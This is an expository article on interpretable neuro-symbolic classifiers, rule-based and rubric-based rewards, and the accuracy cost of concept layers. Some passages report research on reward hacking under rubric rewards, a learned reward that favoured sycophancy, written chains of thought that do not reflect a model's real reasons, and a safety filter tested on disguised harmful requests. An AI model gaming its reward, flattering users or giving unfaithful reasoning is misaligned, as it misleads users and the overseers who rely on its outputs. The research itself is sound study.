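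The jump from "off" to "on" has no useful gradient, so Qiao and colleagues use a standard workaround that treats the jump, within limits, as a straight line when calculating weight changes. They also penalize the number of rules and conditions, which pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero.

They tested DR-Net on four datasets with ready-made columns, such as census records. Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of a six-layer neural network's. On telescope signals, for example, it scored 84.4%, against 87.1% for the network and 80.6% for an ordinary decision tree. The reported sizes, which add rules and conditions together, imply roughly 2 to 18 rules per dataset. The census rules averaged 13.5 conditions each, which is a lot to keep in mind. The results support Rudin's claim about data with meaningful columns, but they don't show how well such rules work when a detector makes errors.

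Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks*, used RL-Net, a descendant of DR-Net, to distinguish four swipes and a push in radar recordings of hand gestures. RL-Net puts its rules in a fixed order and uses the first one that fires. Its five inputs are the hand's distance and speed, two angles and the signal strength, which come from conventional signal processing rather than a neural detector.

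RL-Net reached an F1 score of about 90%, compared with 79.7% for MIRA, a hand-tuned rule-based system, and 95% for a neural network. F1 combines the share of a gesture's detections that are correct with the share of its occurrences that are detected. Small changes to the training had raised RL-Net's score from 84% and cut its conditions from about 240 to about 56.

Seifi and colleagues then tuned one version of RL-Net to each of six new users. The average score rose from about 90% to 93%, while the rules fell from seven to five and the conditions from 36 to about 27. The abstract presents this as a favourable trade-off, but MIRA's hand-tuned rules reached 94.9% once they had been calibrated to individual users, so personal calibration removed the learned rules' advantage in this experiment. The neural network scored 90.2%, although it also had to detect when a gesture was happening.

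### When rounding breaks the rules

DR-Net uses hard logic throughout training. Neural DNF models start soft and harden later. (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an OR of several ANDs.) Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, represent false as −1 and true as 1, and compute

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|).

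The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If δ is 1, the neuron behaves as AND. For instance, with two weights of 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6. Two true inputs give 12 − 6 = 6, which tanh turns into almost exactly 1, while one true and one false input give −6, which becomes almost −1. If δ is −1, β becomes +6 and one true input is enough, so the neuron behaves as OR. Training begins with δ close to zero and gradually increases its size.

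To extract rules from a neural DNF model, Baugh and colleagues remove weights that barely affect the result, retrain the others, and round each remaining weight to 6, −6 or zero. They tested this on CUB using the annotated attributes instead of a detector's outputs. After the usual cleaning, every bird of a species has the same attributes, so the task is close to looking up a species in a table. The neural DNF model, an ordinary neural network and a decision tree identified every test bird correctly.

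The extracted rules were perfect with up to 20 species, but their score fell to 0.636 with 50 species and 0.225 with all 200. The score gives partial credit when the rules name several species including the right one. Just before rounding, the 200-species model had scored 0.948, so rounding caused most of the drop. FastLAS, a purely symbolic rule learner, found perfect rules for up to 100 species but ran out of memory at 200.

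A designer therefore has to choose between using the unrounded network to make decisions, which the rules only approximate, and using the rules themselves, which results in many more mistakes.

Accuracy can also be lost during training, before the weights are rounded. On a set of text reports with 22 possible labels, the neural DNF model and its extracted rules both scored 0.094, compared with 0.545 for an ordinary neural network. The model had reached about 0.45 early in training, but its score fell as δ grew and made the neurons act more like logic gates. Simplifying the rules can improve accuracy. In *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a system for predicting the next event in a sequence simplifies its learned rules and then retrains only its output layer. Its accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others.

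### Training a detector through fixed rules

When the rules are known but the concepts are unlabelled, probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog (Manhaeve et al., 2018) can use the rules to train the detector. In the standard example, the detector learns to recognise handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sum. This task is still among the 18 benchmark tasks in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026).

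For each image, the detector outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The rule of addition determines which pairs of digits give the labelled sum s, and the system adds up the probabilities of those pairs:

P(s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s.

Training then minimises −log P(s). Because this formula contains only sums and products, gradients can flow back through it to the detector.

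Suppose the labelled sum is 1, so the digits must be 0 and 1 in some order. The detector gives the first image a probability of 0.6 for "0" and 0.3 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.7 for "1". The probability of the correct sum is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. A small increase in the first image's probability of "0" raises this total by 0.7 times as much, because the second image is probably a 1, while the same increase in its probability of "1" raises it by only 0.2 times as much. Training therefore pushes the prediction for the first image mainly towards "0", although nobody has labelled that image.

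The arithmetic gets harder as the rules grow. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, the logical formula for digit addition has 39 variables and 364 clauses, while the formula for another benchmark task has 129,648 clauses. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) notes that a person can't necessarily work through the reasoning layers in such systems. It also warns that training on final answers alone can produce correct answers from concepts with the wrong meanings.

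A system can also learn the rules and the concepts together. One experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) used noughts-and-crosses boards in which handwritten digits stood for the marks. The detector had three unnamed outputs for each square. After training, the researchers checked which output responded consistently to X, O or a blank, and used those names in the learned rules.

### Turning a network's filters into words

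Naming outputs afterwards is also the idea behind NeSyFOLD, which starts from an image network that somebody has already trained. Such a network contains filters, small pattern detectors that it applies across the whole image. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace everything after the last layer of filters with rules, in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record how strongly each filter responds.
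2. Convert each response to yes or no. The threshold for a filter is 0.6 times its average response plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
3. Give the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin".
4. Name each filter that appears in the rules after the objects it responds to.

A finished rule might classify a room as a bathroom if "bathtub" is true, "bed" is false and a listed exception doesn't apply. Although the rules make the decisions themselves, Padalkar and colleagues also report the rules' fidelity to the original network. The results below are for a version with extra training that ties each class to a few filters. Rule-set size is the total number of conditions in the rules.

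| Task | Original network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 |

For rooms, the accuracy gap grows from 5 points with two classes to 26 points with ten. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no conversion, which discards more information as the rules depend on more filters. They suggest that results are better for traffic signs because the signs have sharper edges. The extra training also helped with traffic signs, where the rules from an ordinary network scored only 75% and needed 418 conditions.

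If the conversion causes the loss of accuracy, training the filters to produce outputs that are nearly on or off should reduce it. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that does this in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. Accuracy rose by 9% on average, the rule sets shrank by 53%, and the accuracy gap to the original network narrowed to about 3%.

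The filters' names are less reliable than the rules. To name a filter, the algorithm takes the ten images that activate it most from a collection in which people have outlined every object. It then calculates how much of the region where the filter responds belongs to each kind of object. A filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets and 0.4 for doors can receive both names.

These names come from a filter's strongest responses, but a rule uses every response above the threshold. If a filter's average response is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, the threshold is 8.8, so an image with a below-average response can still make "bathtub" true. Single network units also often respond to several unrelated things, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

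Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by looking at the region that activated each filter. They counted a name as correct if any object listed in it was visible, and examined only images that the rules had classified correctly. Both choices make the names look more accurate. Predictably, filters with longer names passed more often.

### Trees without named concepts

Some models are shaped like trees but have no symbolic layer in the sense used here. In Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree, each split uses a learned filter w and bias b to compute the probability of going right, σ(x·w + b), from the pixels x. Each leaf contains a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. The prediction comes from the leaf with the most probable path, so the explanation is the filters along that path.

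A decision tree trained with the help of a neural network's predictions came within about 2.5 percentage points of the network's accuracy on handwritten digits. These predictions are more informative than bare labels, since they can show, for example, that a particular 3 resembles an 8. But the extra information didn't close the gap on a dataset of measurements of printed letters, where the tree scored 81.0% and the group of networks used to train it scored 95.9%. The tree has to work from the raw input, without the layers of features that a network builds.

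Neural-backed decision trees avoid that problem by keeping those layers. In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replaced only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer normally holds a list of weights for each class, and multiplying the list by the image's features gives the class's score. They used these lists as the leaves of a tree and built the branches by repeatedly pairing the most similar ones. The weights at each branching point are the average of all the leaves below it.

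On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the tree scored 76.60% and the original network 77.23%. On two smaller datasets it slightly beat the original:

| Dataset and network | Original network | Tree | Retrained network with its normal last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 76.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.87% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 66.55% |
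| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 68.51% |

The last column matters because Wan and colleagues retrained the network with an extra penalty for wrong turns in the tree, which improved the network even with its normal last layer. Compared with that retrained network, the tree gains almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and loses 0.8 to 2.3 points on TinyImageNet.

These losses are small mainly because every branching point receives the full list of features, rather than only a set of named concepts. Each branching point's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it, so its score is the average of those classes' scores. The choice between "animal" and "vehicle" therefore compares the average animal score with the average vehicle score, which largely regroups what the network had already computed.

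Soft paths also help. The tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and selects the leaf with the highest product. Suppose the first step assigns 0.45 to "animal" and 0.55 to "vehicle". If the next step assigns 0.99 to "cat" among the animals but splits the vehicles 0.55 to 0.45, the tree selects "cat", with a product of 0.45 against 0.30 for the best vehicle. An ordinary tree would have taken the vehicle branch and could not then have selected "cat".

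The retraining makes the biggest difference. Without it, the ResNet18 tree scored only 61.93% on CIFAR-100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet. An ordinary tree, grown by information gain on the network's features, scored 64.45% and 52.09%. So replacing a network's last layer with a tree can hurt accuracy if the features haven't been trained for it.

Wan and colleagues named the branching points with WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. A point above the leaves "dog" and "cat" is named "mammal", their closest shared category. These names can miss what the classes have in common visually. Fish and boats may belong together because both appear in water, but WordNet has no category for that.

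One test of the names used images from classes the tree had never seen, such as turtles. The "animal or vehicle" split sorted 74.8% of them correctly, compared with 66.1% for the original network and about half for guessing. The name therefore describes the split fairly well, but it plays no part in the computation. A user who disagrees with "vehicle" can force the tree down the other branch, but can't correct a "wheels" or "fur" value because the tree has none.

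## Can a language model answer the questions in a decision tree?

An image detector usually needs annotated examples of every concept. For text, a designer can instead write each concept as a question for a language model to answer. The model then acts as the detector, and an explicit rule or tree combines its answers.

In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had a language model read legal cases and record which conditions of the hearsay rule held. A logic program then applied the rule. Roughly, a statement is hearsay if somebody made it outside court and a party introduces it to prove that what it asserts is true. They used the same design for clinical trial eligibility and a task about methods in scientific papers. Across eleven language models, it was more accurate overall than giving a model a few worked examples and asking for the verdict. Breaking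 the question up explained part of the gain, and the logic program added a substantial share.

### Questions with three possible answers

The law supplies the structure of the hearsay rule, whereas *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) learns a tree's structure from data. The system stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately. Each question has written criteria for answering Yes, No or Unknown. Unknown is separate from No because many rules treat an unmet condition differently from one the text doesn't settle. A model called the judge chooses an answer and gives a probability for each option. The main judge in the paper is JEV, a hosted model from TypeSafe.

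The system builds a tree through a form of sequential training. It first collects the judge's answers on a set of labelled cases, then chooses splits by information gain, with three branches at each split instead of two.

The main test was ShARC, a dataset in which each case contains a written rule, a user's question, a description of the user's situation and any earlier dialogue. The correct decision is Yes, No, Irrelevant or More, where More means the system needs to ask the user something else. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for these four decisions.

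| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| JEV asked directly for the decision | 68.23% | 0.714 |
| Tree built for a different judge, run with JEV | 47.87% | 0.369 |
| Tree built on JEV's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% | 0.656 |
| The same after a round of new questions | 67.70% | 0.722 |

The best tree made 44 fewer correct decisions than the direct method on 8,276 test cases, and used an average of 2.99 questions per case. Its macro F1 was slightly higher because it was better at recognising irrelevant rules.

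The baseline is the same judge asked once for a decision, not the strongest model available, so the result shows only that JEV loses little accuracy by working through a tree. Unlike the baseline, the tree also learned from 5,243 labelled cases, which may have made up for accuracy lost by splitting the decision into parts.

In one case, the rule says that people who are new to tax credits need to order a claim form. A user asks whether to order one, but the scenario gives only the user's place of residence. The system recorded this path:

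1. Does the scenario confirm a required condition? Unknown (probability 0.94).
2. Is the question about the rule's topic? Yes (0.90).
3. Does the scenario state that the condition is not satisfied? Unknown (0.79).

The decision was More. The path is easy to follow, but the third step made no difference, because all three possible answers there lead to More. Gao and colleagues found a similar redundant question on a neighbouring branch, and the two came up in 1,786 test cases. The algorithm had kept both questions because they separated the training cases a little, though not enough to change the most common decision in any group. A reviewer who reads the tree can find such questions and delete them without changing any decision.

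A path also doesn't show how reliable its last step is. At one point in the tree, the judge decides whether the rule lists alternative conditions, any one of which is enough. If it doesn't, the tree answers No, on the reasoning that the user has no other way to qualify. That No was correct in only 229 of the 445 test cases that reached it.

### A tree fits the judge it was built for

Accuracy fell to 47.87% when JEV answered the questions in a tree built for another judge. Gao and colleagues explain this by comparing how the two judges answered one question on the same 5,243 cases:

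| Judge | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier local judge | 199 | 5,044 | 0 |
| JEV | 2,156 | 1,843 | 1,244 |

A tree grown on the local judge's answers has no examples of Unknown at this question and treats Yes as rare. Many cases therefore go down the wrong branches when JEV answers the questions. Growing a new tree on JEV's answers fixed most of the problem, even with a smaller pool of questions.

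The counts also imply that the judges disagreed on at least 3,201 of the cases (61%), and in each of those cases at most one judge can have applied the written criteria correctly. The algorithm can build a useful tree from any answers that correlate with the decision, even incorrect ones, so the tree's accuracy is weak evidence that the judge is answering the question as written.

If a provider updates a hosted model, the owner of the tree may also have to grow a new tree, which anyone who approved the old one would need to check.

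### Repairing a single node

Gao and colleagues' main argument for the tree is that people can repair it one piece at a time. They tested this on BANKING77, a set of customer-service queries with 77 possible intents, such as a lost card. The correct intent determines the correct answer to every question in the tree, so they could check each step automatically. Of the first tree's 553 wrong decisions, 542 had at least one wrong answer on the path.

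The first tree's accuracy was 82.04%. It rose to 84.83% when the researchers chose the thresholds, the scores at which answers count as Yes, by their effect on the whole tree instead of question by question. Reviewers then examined 122 suspicious answers and confirmed 83 as the judge's errors. After the researchers retrained the judge on those corrections, reworded 14 ambiguous questions and regrew the tree, accuracy reached 86.16%. Two-thirds of the improvement came from changing the thresholds, which didn't require anyone to look at a node. The experiment compared the tree only with its earlier versions, not with an ordinary classifier.

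The clearest example of a useful split comes from Chinese advertising rules. One clause bans claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns children's development. Gao and colleagues first gave JEV the whole clause as one question, and then split it into a question about the claim and a question about the exemption:

| Version | Violations found | False alarms | Violations missed |
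|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Claim, then exemption | 15 | 5 | 3 |

Total errors fell from 24 to 8, but the system began to miss violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. The test also used only 65 listings, drawn from the development set.

One of the missed listings advertised a "height-growth artifact" containing seaweed calcium. The judge detected the claim but also answered Yes to the exemption, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing didn't mention a child. A reviewer can change that answer to No, attach the relevant phrase and rerun the tree, which then returns a violation. The correction can also become training data for the judge.

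Changing the questions themselves has wider effects. In the ShARC experiment, a language model read the tree's mistakes and proposed eight new questions. The regrown tree corrected 975 test decisions but got 701 wrong that the original tree had got right.

Gao and colleagues also trained a language model to edit trees by adding questions, rebuilding branches and undoing changes that lowered the score. Starting from a tree with 64.47% accuracy on 349 development cases, the model produced trees with 73.35% and 70.20% accuracy in two runs. JEV's direct answers scored 62.46% on the same cases. These results are promising, but they come from only two short runs and don't cover the full test set.

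### Prompts as splits and rules over risk scores

Before SemTree, *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) fitted a tree to a language model's answers. It used the tree to get better results from small models without retraining them. Each split is a prompt, usually containing randomly chosen labelled examples, and the model's output determines which of two branches to take.

With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the tree averaged 82.9% accuracy on 13 text-classification datasets and called the model about nine times per case. A single prompt with examples averaged 69.7%, and a combination of 40 prompts averaged 80.4%. However, a tree built on GPT-2 Large beat a retrained version of the same model on only 3 of the 11 datasets where the paper gives both results. On a dataset of emotions, the tree scored 46.4% and the retrained model scored 81.9%.

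Morris and colleagues acknowledge that splits based on random examples are hard to interpret. They also tried prompts with plain-language questions, such as whether the emotion in a tweet is love, which make the tree readable. But the tree has no Unknown branch, so the model has to choose a branch even when the text doesn't settle the question.

Rules can also combine scores without forming a tree. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) does this to filter unsafe text. Existing detectors give each text a probability for categories such as self-harm and an overall probability of being unsafe. Hand-written rules link these, for example "self-harm implies unsafe", and each rule has a weight w. For each combination of true and false values, the system multiplies the detectors' probabilities together, then multiplies the result by eʷ for each rule the combination satisfies.

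Suppose the detectors give 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for unsafe, and the only rule has a weight of 2, so that eʷ is about 7.39:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Detectors' product | Rule satisfied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The two unsafe rows account for 2.96 of the total of 4.32, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.68.

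Kang and Li compared this with simply taking the highest detector score. The rules averaged an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.869 on six datasets, while taking the highest score averaged 0.816. The area is 1 if every unsafe text ranks above every safe one. This is a fair test of the symbolic layer because both methods used the same detectors.

The rules also flagged 98.7% of harmful requests disguised by several kinds of attack, against 74.7% for the highest score. That result is harder to interpret because the test contained no harmless requests, and rules of the form "self-harm implies unsafe" raise the final probability, so some increase in detections is expected. Each rule is readable, but the output is a sum over all combinations of the variables' values, so a user can't follow a single path to it. Twenty variables have over a million combinations. Kang and Li reduce the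 computation by grouping related categories and reasoning about one group at a time.

### Weighted sums as training rewards

Language-model developers use similar scoring formulas during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from another neural network trained on people's choices between answers, and it is hard to tell what that network rewards.

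Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, at OpenAI, added a readable part. A grader model estimates the probability of simple propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The total reward is

R = R₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R₀ is the ordinary neural reward, φᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Most features are the grader's probabilities for single propositions, and a few combine several into classes such as "ideal". Depending on whether the model should refuse a request, there are between 18 and 23 features.

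To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated answers whose correct ranking they already knew, such as a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers correctly, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's prompts.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
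|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The rules have a higher F1 score because they produce far fewer unnecessary refusals, but they also allow some unsafe answers. The formula is only partly transparent because R₀ is still a neural network, and it acts as a side channel around the named propositions.

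Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they rate an answer against a whole policy. However, accuracy depended heavily on the size of the grader. The largest model averaged 93.6% on the propositions, while the smallest averaged 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't always help. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four judge models assessed whether a reference supported an answer. On one dataset, ASQA, they were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate when they assessed the whole answer than when they first broke it into separate claims. This result doesn't directly conflict with that of Mu and colleagues, who split the standard rather than the answer. But *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule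 Interpreters* (2026) found that judges also give verdicts on a full set of rules that are inconsistent with their verdicts on the same rules taken separately.

Neither Yes nor No is a sensible answer when a rule is also irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection in a conversation about cybercrime. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) scores each rule as the probability of Yes minus the probability of No, so the score is near zero when both are low. SemTree's Unknown answer serves a similar purpose, but has its own branch.

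### Rubrics written for each question

Mu and colleagues used one set of propositions for each kind of response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for every question in a training set, guided by a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The rubric lists the right formula and a dose of about 150 mEq as essential. It lists as important an explanation of why the patient should get only part of the calculated amount.

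Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria. If these three were the only criteria, an answer with the right formula and dose but no explanation would score 2.0 / 2.7, or about 0.74.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose one overall score. This version worked best, and it had a readable list of criteria but no readable rule for combining them. They describe fixed weights as easier to control but "brittle".

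Using that version, they compared sources of rubrics on 1,000 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark. Training with rubrics based on reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, and training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. When the judge rated answers without a rubric, the score was 23.9%, or 31.7% with a reference answer. The reference answer alone therefore provided much of the improvement.

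GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the final answers in the main experiments, which can overstate the gains from training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) later trained models with the same judge and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the panel's scores levelled off. At the first check on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end, it rejected 65%. When a stronger judge supplied the rewards, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

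The most common error, at 33% of cases, was giving full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two seems an obvious fix, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the stronger judge, the panel favoured the trained model over the original on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors and unwanted content. The model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims.

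*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell while the training score kept rising. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. Another option is to add rewards that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which this combination beat either kind of reward alone.

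Readable weights can still reveal problems. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, then fitted a weighted sum of 89 of them to a language model's own rankings of answers. For one model, Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured telling users what they wanted to hear, which the constitution explicitly discourages.

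Because the weight had a name, Gaebler and colleagues could find it and replace it with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text after the user claimed to like or dislike it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially but didn't disappear, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

In another experiment, the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data. Ordinary neural reward models passed the bias on to the trained model, while the weighted sum passed on little of it. The rubric could penalise unequal treatment but had no criterion for which gender should benefit, so in this case leaving information out of the concepts was an advantage. However, they trained the model on the best answers from a fixed pool, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the reward than the reinforcement learning that Mahmoud and colleagues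 studied.

### The executed path and the written chain of thought

A language model can also explain a decision by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. This requires no tree, but the written reasoning may not be what caused the answer. Gao and colleagues cite three studies of this problem. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a misleading feature of the input biased a model's answers, and that the written reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the feature. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short or corrupted the reasoning and found that the answer often stayed the same. Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in models trained specifically to reason.

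Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that the readable steps should be values that the rest of the computation depends on. For example, a customer-service system could calculate a refund as a separate value, which a person could check and change before the system paid it. SemTree's answers meet this condition because a different answer sends the case down a different branch. Some answers still don't affect the decision, as in the tax-credit example, but a reader can see that from the tree. With a chain of thought, finding out requires experiments on the model.

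This advantage applies only after the judge has answered. The path shows that the judge treated the seaweed calcium listing as exempt, but not what in the listing led it to do so. The reviewer chose the phrase stored with the correction, and the judge may have relied on something else. Asking the judge for a written reason would bring back the problem with chains of thought.

Narrower questions can leave less of the decision unexplained, but a neural network still answers the question at each node. A path therefore explains less when each question covers more of the decision. For example, a tree with the single question "Does this listing break the rules?" would have perfect trace faithfulness but explain almost nothing.

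## How much accuracy does a symbolic layer cost?

Splitting a decision into named parts makes it easier to follow, but the split can throw away information that an end-to-end model would have used. The accuracy gap is the accuracy of a comparable end-to-end model minus that of the hybrid on the same test, so a negative gap means that the hybrid did better. A gap can have four causes:

- The decision depends on something in the input that no concept records.
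- The detector gets concepts wrong.
- The symbolic layer is too simple for the true relation between concepts and decision.
- Turning soft concept values into hard ones discards information.

A designer can tell these sources of error apart by changing one part of the system at a time. Giving the layer the true concepts as input removes the detector's errors, so any remaining mistakes come from missing concepts or from a layer that is too simple. If a small neural network makes fewer mistakes on the same true concepts, the original layer was too simple. Running the system on the detector's soft values and then on hard ones shows how much accuracy is lost in the conversion.

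### When the concepts leave something out

A set of concepts is complete if I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the input, C the true concepts and Y the correct decision. Someone who already knows the concepts then learns nothing more about the decision by looking at the input. In practice the value only has to be near zero. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), turn this into a score between 0 and 1:

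completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

This is the share of the available information about the decision that the concepts contain.

Concepts can contain most of the information about a class and still leave most decisions wrong. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple example of incomplete concepts. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which fall into 20 groups of five. Suppose the group is the only concept. If the classes are equally common and a photograph always settles the class, identifying the class takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the group provides log₂ 20 = 4.32 of them, so completeness is 65%. Even the best possible layer must then guess among five classes, which limits its accuracy to 20%.

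Missing information can also be harmless. If the concepts make "duck" 90% likely, and the photograph could only change that figure to somewhere between 80% and 99%, the answer is "duck" either way.

Whether CUB's 112 attributes are complete depends on what counts as a true concept. Havasi and colleagues treat them as complete because the cleaned attributes identify the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe the concepts as incomplete in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained three kinds of classifier on the original annotations, which record what one person saw in each photograph, and the best classifier named the species correctly in only 37.5% of test cases.

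The cleaned and original labels agree on only about 82% of the photograph–attribute pairs, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be out of view. Saralajew and colleagues caution that 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because annotators made mistakes and a network can detect gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But a user checking the concepts against a photograph can use only what is visible in it, so the original labels are the better guide to what that user could verify.

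True concepts can contain information that the input lacks. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a bird's belly colour, which might identify the species but be hidden in the photograph. This doesn't widen the accuracy gap, because an end-to-end model lacks that information too.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use "completeness" differently, to mean how well the concepts can reproduce a given model's outputs. If a faulty network calls every bird on water a duck, the concept "water" alone is complete in that sense, although it is a poor guide to which birds are ducks.

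### Small detector errors add up

Suppose a rule requires five conditions, all five hold, and the detector recognises each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The rule fires in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases, so a 5% miss rate for each condition becomes a 23% miss rate for the rule. With ten conditions, the rule would fire in only 60% of cases.

False alarms are rarer. When only four of the five conditions hold, the rule fires only if the detector gets those four right and the fifth wrong, which happens in 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 4%, of cases. A long AND rule therefore errs mostly by failing to fire. Requiring any four of the five conditions would make the rule fire in 98% of the cases where all five hold, up from 77%, but it would also fire in 82% of the cases where only four hold. A weighted sum is usually less sensitive to a missed concept, since the miss lowers the total but doesn't automatically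 change the decision.

Real detector errors are often far from independent. The independently trained bird detector built by Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of concept values wrong on average. If those errors were independent, all 112 values would be right in only about 2% of photographs. When Havasi and colleagues replicated the setup, all 112 were right in 48%. The errors must therefore cluster in certain photographs. This is probably because, with the cleaned labels, a detector that recognises the species can get every value right, while one that mistakes the species can get many wrong.

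Predicting each concept separately causes another problem. Suppose an animal could have either fur or scales, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.5. If these probabilities are treated as independent, they imply a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither, so half of the probability goes to combinations that may be impossible. Havasi and colleagues had the detector use its earlier concept predictions when predicting each new one. The share of bird photographs with every concept right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%.

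### Simple layers and hard values

A weighted sum can't express "exactly one of these two", as the arctic fox example showed. If detection is perfect and the four combinations of two yes-or-no concepts are equally common, a tree or a logic gate can reach 100% accuracy, but the best weighted sum gets only three of the four combinations right, which limits it to 75%.

This limit matters less on the standard tests. Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that graded the knee x-rays with a weighted sum, and accuracy stayed about the same until users began correcting concepts. On CUB's original annotations, the 37.5% was the best result among three layers (a weighted sum, a neural network and a large combination of decision trees), so an overly simple layer doesn't explain the low figure.

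The accuracy lost by using hard values varies more. Saralajew and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model, then fitted new weighted sums to its concept values, first as soft values and then converted to yes or no. The conversion lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with the cleaned labels and 5.1 with the original labels. The detector is less certain about what is visible in a particular photograph, so converting its soft values probably discards more information. The NeSyFOLD experiments described earlier used filter responses as concepts, although nobody had trained them to be on or off. There, the whole replacement of the network with rules lowered accuracy by up to 26 points.

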